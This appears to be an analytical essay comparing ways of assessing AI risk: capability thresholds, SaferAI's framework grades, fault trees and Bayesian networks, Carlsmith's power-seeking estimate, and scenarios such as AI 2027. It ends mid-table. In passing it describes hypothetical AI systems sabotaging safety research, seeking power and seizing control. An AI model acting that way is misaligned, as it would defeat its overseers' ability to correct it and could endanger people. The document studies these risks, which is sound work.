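METR published two documents on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI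 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the range around that estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The threshold of two is therefore well within the range of uncertainty. Outsiders can't narrow that range themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

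Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety report that judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

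Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for problems, regular checks of its models' behaviour, and an in-house team or system that is better at getting around its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. Much of this work began early. The company had launched the security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal of outperforming outside testers on 6 October, five weeks before the filing. This early work is the best evidence from this case that a list entry with a threshold can organise work in advance, although Anthropic might have done the same work without one.

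Whether the company must obtain an external review is less certain. That duty applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the research threshold. Since the November statement is based on future models, a strict reader could argue that it doesn't trigger the duty yet. In any case, METR had already reviewed the August report.

### SaferAI's grades

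Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

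| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification includes classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and risk modelling. Even a company that combined everyone's best work in this area would earn less than half the available marks. Most companies scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. One would expect this weakness with a short list, and it is why the European code adds a duty to search. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. Without a figure for acceptable risk, nobody can check whether a threshold is in the right place.

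The grades measure how far company frameworks are from a particular ideal. The criteria adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries, following a framework whose lead author is also one of the graders. The idea that those practices would make AI safer is an inference from other fields. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also graded the company frameworks before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's 34% does not apply to its current version.

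### Capabilities are not risks

Touzet and colleagues' objection that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself, applies to most of these thresholds. Two models with the same test score can pose very different risks if one is available to everyone and the other only to 50 vetted researchers.

Developers tie thresholds to capabilities largely because they can measure capabilities before release. A threshold based on how often people use a model to attempt mass murder would be useless as a warning, because a company could observe this only after the attempts had happened. A capability threshold can provide a warning without measuring the risk itself, but it must be set at the right level, which depends on assumptions about attackers, defences and consequences.

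Anthropic has partly addressed the objection. Its sabotage threshold depends on what a system can do, but also on what it can access and how much people rely on it. Its risk reports must also consider capabilities, pathways to harm and safeguards together to assess the remaining risk.

The European code goes further on paper. Its Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model every systemic risk they identify, using at least "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code doesn't define the phrase and that specialists don't agree on what it means. A company could plausibly comply by producing either a diagram or a full set of probabilities.

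### Harms that fail the entry test

OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude harms that develop slowly or are hard to measure. For example, grid operators who rely on AI lose their manual skills over years, in small steps that each look reversible, and no test of a model before release would reveal the loss. This risk would probably fail the criteria of measurability and immediacy. Competition between companies and the concentration of power, both in the top five of the Delphi survey, are just as hard to measure by testing a model. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because of the same criteria, a decision Mowshowitz disputes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

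The need to measure risks also narrows the entries on the list. Anthropic's research threshold covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research. It explains that AI research is easier to assess and probably suits current models best, and that faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other threats.

Developers mainly defend these frameworks by saying they were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and wants to keep the framework focused on the measures it considers most central. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise presents a sharper focus on specific risks as an improvement. Covering more risks involves a trade-off, since a duty that depends on something nobody can measure is easy to evade.

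The defence works only if the excluded harms get comparable attention elsewhere. At Anthropic, the risk reports and external reviews cover catastrophic risks, so a slow harm handled under the usage policy doesn't get the same scrutiny. A company could narrow that gap without a capability test for every harm. For instance, it could commit to a review whenever surveys showed that the share of grid operators who could still run the system by hand had fallen below a set level.

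## The case for models of how harm comes about

A company that follows thresholds knows when it has to act, but not how a capability would lead to harm or which precaution would prevent the most harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that anyone who sets priorities needs to map the whole chain of steps from hazard to harm and estimate how likely each step is. Analysts who don't map the chain tend to put numbers on whatever is easy to measure, such as a model's score on a hacking test. They also need the likelihood estimates to tell which of two precautions is worth more.

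*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that numbers also make it possible to show that a prediction is wrong. If analysts predict that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold and losses stay flat, they know they have to revise their work, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to disprove. Regulators can set limits in numbers too. The US aviation authority requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

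The evidence comes mostly from other industries. Touzet and colleagues, who like Murray and colleagues work mainly at SaferAI, credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. Analysts in those industries can check their models against decades of operation. AI has no comparable record, so the claim that modelling would make it safer is an inference.

### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

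A fault tree traces a harm back to its possible causes. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top, such as a regional blackout, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. The blackout might require both a control failure and operators who fail to contain it (AND), while either faulty code or an attack could cause the control failure (OR).

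The analyst can use the finished tree to identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. In this tree, one set is faulty code with a failed response, and the other is an attack with a failed response. Since the failed response appears in both, better operator training would help against either cause.

An event tree runs forwards from a single event and splits wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Touzet and colleagues start one with the release of a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread grid failure.

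Engineers often combine event trees and fault trees, using an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees for the chance that each safeguard fails. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Kaplan and Garrick tried to answer that study's critics with their row for "other".

Both trees are used to find things that fail, but accidents can also happen when every part does its job but the parts interact badly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find these cases. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback, and asks which commands would be dangerous if they came at the wrong time or not at all. In the blackout, the dangerous omission is that nobody cuts demand. The operators may follow their instructions exactly and still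 not cut it, because the control room screens show a stable grid.

Chin recommends STPA for risks that involve feedback loops or cascading failures. The method produces a list of dangerous commands and the conditions that lead to them, but no probabilities, so it is more useful to an engineer who designs safeguards than to a funder who has to compare risks.

### The power grid with new figures

A chain of steps works like an AND gate, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, as in the earlier blackout example:

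P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a vendor ships far more AI-written code than the one in the first section. The figures are again invented. In any year there is a 0.5 chance that the coding model writes a serious flaw into an update, a 0.2 chance that the flaw passes review, a 0.3 chance that it then reaches a critical system, and a 0.1 chance that it causes an outage there. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of such an outage of 0.003, or three in 1,000.

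Now suppose the reviewer relies on the same AI model that wrote the code. A model is likely to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes, so the chance of a flaw passing review might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. That would raise the yearly risk from 0.003 to 0.009. If a flat list had separate, accurate entries for insecure code and overreliance on AI, readers still could not tell from it that overreliance had tripled the danger from insecure code.

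The best place to intervene is the step that a precaution can cut by the largest proportion for its cost. Here are four precautions for the vendor whose reviewer uses the same model:

| Precaution | Step it changes | Yearly chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9% |
| Have a different model, or a person without AI, review the code | Passes review: 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Use a coding model that makes half as many serious errors | Flaw written: 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.45% |
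| Install updates in stages | Reaches a critical system: 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Drill operators in running the grid by hand | Causes an outage: 0.1 to 0.08 | 0.72% |

If the four options cost about the same, independent review is the best choice because it removes two-thirds of the risk, and the drills rank last.

That ranking holds only for this one chain. Grids also fail because of storms, attacks and worn-out equipment. For an event that can happen in several independent ways, analysts use the formula for an OR gate:

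P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₘ)

Suppose all other causes together have a 5% chance of producing an outage in a year. With the 0.9% from faulty code, the total is about 5.9%. Independent review lowers the total to 5.3%. If drills also cut the risk from the other causes by a fifth, they lower it to 4.7%. Drills, which ranked last when only the faulty-code chain was considered, are now better than review. An analyst who models only the AI pathway would therefore give the grid operator poor advice, although the advice to the software vendor would still be sound.

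### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with one set for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. In the grid example, an arrow runs from "reviewer uses the same model" to "flaw passes review". If there is an even chance that the vendor's reviewers use the same model, the chance that a flaw passes is 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, and the yearly risk is 0.006.

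Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an outage. Suppose an outage from this cause has occurred and nobody yet knows how the vendor reviewed its code. Vendors with same-model review account for 0.0045 of the 0.006 probability of such an outage, so the chance that this vendor used same-model review rises from 50% to 75%, and an investigator would check for it first.

Researchers on AI risk favour these networks mainly because their estimates can be revised. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that fault trees are too static for AI systems that keep changing, whereas a network can absorb new test results, incident reports and expert opinion as they arrive. They cite uses of networks where accident data is scarce, including for ship collisions and fires that spread between units of a chemical plant. Murray and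 colleagues use both methods, placing small fault and event trees inside a larger network.

### SaferAI's method and its use on cyber risk

Murray and colleagues set out six steps for putting a number on a risk from AI:

1. Choose a set of representative pathways.
2. Break each pathway into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
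3. Estimate all of these as they would be without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, which at present are mostly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total damage per year.

The first step is already highly selective. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method in 560 ways. They discarded implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and looked for pathways where AI would help the attacker most.

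The second step separates effects that a single capability score would blur together. Suppose that 200 groups each try a certain fraud five times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that a success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI lets each group make twice as many attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage is $30 million. Most of that increase comes from the number of attempts, which a test of skill alone would not measure. (These figures are invented too.)

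The fifth step uses test results to estimate what would happen outside the laboratory. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete one stage of an attack if it had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again. In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting ranges and calculates the damage each time, which shows how uncertain the total is.

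Modelling one pathway can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks, as they should, and closely matched the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. Agreement with only one group is modest support for using a model this way, and it shows that the human groups differed.

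They also ran a small check on the baseline figures. They sent one expert 12 probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors in a field with good data, but the check involved only one reviewer and did not test any estimate of what AI adds.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine pathways. Four specialists helped choose the pathways, and nine contributed to the estimates of how much AI helps attackers. In the models, AI increased the risk across types of attack, but for different reasons. In some, it made attackers more capable, while in others it let them work faster or brought in people who previously lacked the skill. These differences matter for priorities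 because a filter that blocks expert-level help does little to prevent a rise in simple attacks.

Murray and colleagues report that one risk model predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems master a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. At least this prediction can be tested, because the increase should be large enough for security firms to notice.

### A network for thresholds, and a method that favours breadth

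Jackson and colleagues designed their network for a different decision, namely whether an AI model has crossed a line that should trigger action. Companies often define that line in words. Microsoft's framework, for instance, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model provides it.

The proposed remedy is to break such a phrase into measurable variables. For phishing, one variable is the increase in the volume of attacks due to AI, which has four possible levels. The probability of each level depends on other variables, such as how easily attackers can get suitable tools and how well current filters work. The variables form a network that ends in the threshold itself, which has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". A developer could change one variable at a time to see which advance in AI would bring the threshold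 closest, or which defence would push it furthest away.

Jackson and colleagues offer the phishing network as an illustration, not a finished threshold. They warn that some of the available data is biased, since security companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats, and that no calculation can settle how much risk is intolerable. If a regulator used the network to estimate a 4% chance of some level of loss, somebody would still have to decide whether 4% is too much.

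Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, worry about the pathways to harm that nobody models. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method, developed in nuclear power and spaceflight, for finding the sequences of events that lead to disaster and estimating how often they occur. It usually relies on parts with known failure rates. An AI system doesn't divide into such parts, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

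Their version for AI starts from a list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors take each item in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible, whether from the system doing a task too well or doing it badly. Then they trace the steps by which that item could lead to harm to people or the environment. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the MIT AI Risk Repository as one source of ideas, so a catalogue and a pathway model can be two stages of the same assessment.

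The price of this breadth is precision. Wisakanto and colleagues say openly that they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures. Touzet and colleagues give the underlying formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Broad probability bands avoid false precision when nobody has good data, but they can hide differences that matter for a decision. If a band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, it contains both the grid with independent review (0.003) and the grid with same-model review (0.009). An assessor would identify the hazard but would not see that switching to independent review cuts its probability by two-thirds.

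### What a workshop of 22 experts found

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk. Developers of all three methods above helped write the paper, so they were partly criticising their own work.

Jackson and colleagues' most damaging point is that most current risk models treat the uncertain quantities in a chain as independent, an assumption the paper calls "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping that code avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of managing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides them all, so that an attacker who manages the first step manages every step, it succeeds 50% of the time. Multiplying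 the five probabilities in that case would underestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of 16.

Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building at present, because modelling the links between quantities requires so many estimates. With n quantities there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five quantities have 10 pairs and ten quantities have 45. Experts would have to estimate many of these links from almost no data, and the added uncertainty could outweigh the gain in realism.

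Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by making each step's probability depend on the success of the steps before it. They concede that other links are missing. For instance, more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but their cyber models don't connect the number of attackers to the chance of success.

Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain feedback loops, because the arrows may never lead back to where they started. But attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. In the blackout scenario, faster releases by one vendor push its rivals to cut their own review teams, which puts more pressure on the first vendor. Analysts can get around the restriction on loops by giving each variable a separate copy for every month or year, but each copy needs its own estimates.

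Which risks get modelled matters even more for priorities. The workshop paper covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the loss-of-control problem. Murray and colleagues aim to cover the four risks in the European code, but they have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks and do not claim it works for bias or job losses. The focus on cyberattacks is practical, since cybersecurity has shared descriptions of how attacks unfold and many recorded incidents. But a funder who supported work only on risks with a quantified pathway would favour cybersecurity because of its data. Power centralisation ranked above false information in the Delphi survey, yet nobody has broken it down into a comparable set of measured steps.

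Nine pathways cover only a small part of what could happen, even within cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues set the probability of unmodelled causes to zero for simplicity, whereas Kaplan and Garrick would have kept a row for them. Workshop participants concluded that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can justify spending money on a precaution, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe to release.

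Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can't check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened. They suggest testing parts of the model with experiments, such as trials that compare novices' performance with and without AI, and building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which precaution helps most, and that may be all a funder needs to choose between safety projects. In the grid example, dividing the chance of a flaw by ten also divides the risk by ten, but independent review is still the best of the four precautions for that chain.

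### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

Analysts have also built chains for risks with no record of incidents. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by seeking power in ways their makers didn't intend. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he estimated the probability of each one assuming that the earlier premises are true.

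| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use seek power in this way and do very great damage | 65% |
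| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith published this estimate in a draft in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

The chain makes it easier to see what people disagree about, because someone who thinks the risk is negligible has to say which premise is much less likely than Carlsmith supposed. The chain also divides up the research, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) used a closely related set of claims to organise the evidence. Different premises point to different kinds of safety work. Research on how to give AI systems the right goals bears on the third premise, while monitoring and the ability to shut systems down bear on the fourth and fifth.

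These figures are one person's judgements, unlike the baseline estimates in the cyber models, which draw on past attacks. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A government can't tell from a range that wide whether power-seeking AI deserves more money than pandemics, though even the lower end would be alarming for a catastrophe of this size.

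### Does multiplying many steps push estimates too low?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities often makes the event seem too unlikely, an error he named the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Together these implied that Trump had less than a 2% chance of winning it. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning put his chance at 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

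Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes an argument that the main mistake is forgetting how much one would have learned by the time a later stage arrives. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than anyone thought at the outset, so the last two stages should get much higher probabilities. The forecaster must imagine a world in which every earlier step has happened, which people find hard.

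The other mistake is reluctance to give any step a probability close to 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to it. If a chain has six steps and each has a true probability of 95%, the whole chain has a probability of about 74%. A cautious analyst who gives each step 85%, which sounds reasonable, gets about 38%. The error grows with each added step, so with enough steps such an analyst could make almost anything look unlikely.

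A chain may also leave out other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's estimate excludes catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking AI, such as people using AI to seize power. Carlsmith states this exclusion, but a reader could still mistake the 5% estimate for the total risk from AI. Experiments with fault trees, described in a later section, suggest that people give too little weight to branches that aren't shown.

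Some critics think Carlsmith's figure is too low even for the risk it covers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low".

Carlsmith has a good answer to the simplest version of the charge, because the premises are explicitly conditional on one another. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. If the number of premises had lowered the estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. Carlsmith acknowledged that this check is weaker than it looks, because someone who has spent months on the six-premise version will be influenced by it when judging the shorter one. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups of people who had seen neither.

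Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the correct result if the conditional probabilities are right. What a forecaster learns from earlier steps can lower later probabilities as well as raise them. For example, a company that noticed its last three safety problems only after they caused trouble is less likely to prevent the fourth in advance.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. Suppose an analyst lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance, because 5% feels suitably small. The OR formula then gives a 40% chance of disaster. If the right figure for each route is 1%, the total is just under 10%. Warnings about AI often list many separate ways for things to go wrong, while reassurances often list everything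 that would have to happen first, so readers have reason to be wary of both.

These errors do less harm when an analyst compares steps within one chain than when a funder compares whole risks. Even if all six of Carlsmith's figures are somewhat low, the third and fifth premises may still be the most doubtful and therefore the most worth studying. But it would be unwise to compare Carlsmith's 5% with a figure that experts gave in a single judgement, as they did in the Delphi survey. Part of the gap could come from the number of steps Carlsmith divided the question into, as well as from the differences in date and severity.

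## The case for scenarios

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and set one deadline, 2070, for all of them, but he did not have to say in which year anything would happen, who would notice the danger or what else would be going on. A scenario writer has to decide all of this. If a company finds in October that its best model is sabotaging safety research, the writer must say what the directors do in November, how the government finds out, and how far behind the nearest rival is. The argument for scenarios is that writers who make these choices discover problems they could overlook in a list or a diagram.

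One example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The team wanted one ending in which people slow AI development and avoid disaster. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls that they tried to write an ending that would still go well if a pause of two or three months was too short to make AI safe. They couldn't make it realistic because it required implausible assumptions about how rival governments would behave. Someone who listed international competition and AI systems with the wrong goals separately would not have run into this difficulty.

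Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, changed his mind about the order of events. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does, which matters for deciding which defence to fund first. Both examples are authors' accounts of their own work, and neither author could compare the result with what the same people would have found if they had spent the time on a list.

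### Planning and forecasting

People write scenarios for two different purposes. In scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s, a group writes several contrasting futures and checks how a plan would fare in each. Nobody has to believe that any of these futures will happen, and they can be useful even if none does. In a forecast, the author writes the single future that seems most plausible at that level of detail, expects readers to compare it with events, and has to correct it if it turns out wrong. The British government and the OECD have published planning scenarios for AI, and *AI 2027* is a forecast.

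### The UK government's five futures

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, prepared its first AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) starts from five variables that are both important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team gave each variable two extremes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), they removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Each future has a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every variable:

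| Variable | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| How open access is | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| How safe AI is | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| How much people use it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| How well countries cooperate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

GO-Science attached no probabilities to its five scenarios. It wanted officials to use them to work backwards from a future they would like, to see how a policy would perform in each, and to test their plans against shocks. It therefore assumed no new British policy and deliberately left out any largely benign future, so a reader who mistook the scenarios for a forecast would be too pessimistic.

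For example, suppose a regulator plans to require that a second, independent AI model check all AI-written code for the power grid. In the "Wild West" future, many developers offer models, so a vendor can easily find another one. In "Knife's Edge", a few companies control access and one system may be far ahead, so no independent model may be good enough to check its work. If the regulator also requires vendors to keep engineers who can review code without AI, the plan works better in both futures. The regulator can reach this conclusion without knowing how likely either future is. GO-Science used similar reasoning to identify three low-regret aims: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and closer international cooperation.

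In June 2026 GO-Science replaced its whole set of scenarios. It made job losses a sixth variable, separate from how widely people use AI, and added a more hopeful future called "Augmented Growth" for balance. Even the lowest capability score now describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. GO-Science again left out likelihoods, arguing that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. It reports that departments across government used the first set to stress-test policies, which is evidence of demand for the scenarios but not evidence that they improved any policy.

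### The OECD's four rates of progress

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) focused on a single variable, the pace of technical progress. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In their four futures, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They scored each future on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and added two variants of each future in which some abilities lag or leap ahead. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems are highly capable but struggle to learn anything new after training.

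They assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out. But they included numbers that readers can check. For example, in the scenario where progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 can complete software tasks that would take a human expert 4 hours, succeeding at least half the time. That task length rises to 2 days if progress slows and 24 days if it continues.

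Their information ran to October 2025. By February 2026, when they published, the figure had reached about 12 hours, according to GO-Science. That is three times what the stalled future allows for 2030, so for software that future was already out of date when it was published. GO-Science cautions that the measure covers well-specified software work and doesn't imply the same independence elsewhere, so the stalled future could still turn out right about robots or social skills.

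The OECD team wanted to give governments a common baseline for policy. Bengio and colleagues adopted the four futures in the *International AI Safety Report* and concluded that governments need contingency plans for several of them. The futures describe what AI systems can do and mostly leave out the harm that might follow. A safety funder using them still has to work out, for instance, what a criminal group could do with a system that completes month-long projects unaided.

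### How the authors built *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models speed up its own AI research. Early in 2027 China steals its best model, which tightens the race between the two countries. Later that year OpenBrain's staff find signs that a newer model is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 AI systems that have taken control kill almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and narrowly keep control.

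AI Futures Project wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team finished the race ending first and thought it was the more likely of the two. Lifland told AXRP that they added the second ending partly to find out what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

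AI 2027 is written as a scenario because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and because dated predictions let people see years later who was right. The format was also meant to reach a wide audience. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario that foresaw American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. AI 2027 concedes that the earlier scenario got many other things wrong.

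AI Futures Project says that *AI 2027* is not a recommendation. It was meant to start a debate and, as Lifland explained, to help people who agreed with it decide what to work on. It gives many forecasts for particular quantities but no probability for the story as a whole.

The most likely story is hard to write, because choosing the most likely outcome for each month makes the story unrealistically calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. An author who does include it has to invent a date and form for it, which will almost certainly be wrong. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events.

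### Dates that moved both ways

The title led many readers to treat 2027 as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo encouraged this at the launch by predicting AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were somewhat later. If 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that it is the wrong one.

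Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028 at publication and later slipped to about 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, close to its original date, because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. In the same update, he moved his median for an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for that milestone moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

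A year after publication, two of the story's authors still had forecasts two years apart. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the story's timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Someone who reads only the story won't see any of this disagreement.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The best-known published criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who examined the timelines model in 2025. The model allowed for the length of task that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling quicker than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

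5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

Under the curve, AI could complete tasks of any length after about four years, whether it started with one-minute or one-hour tasks. titotal objected that there was too little evidence for a curve that affected the result so much.

Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were good and that the team had changed the model because of them. He rejected the broader argument that such forecasts have little value. The team released a substantially revised model on 31 December 2025, but Lifland still says the dates shift a lot with the assumption about faster-than-exponential growth, so titotal's criticism on that point still applies.

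It weakens the story less than one might expect, because the story's dates did not come from the model. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement when the project began. Lifland explained that he and his co-authors finished the timelines forecast late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and that the forecast mainly served to explain their reasoning.

### How the predictions have fared

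Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first year with events:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
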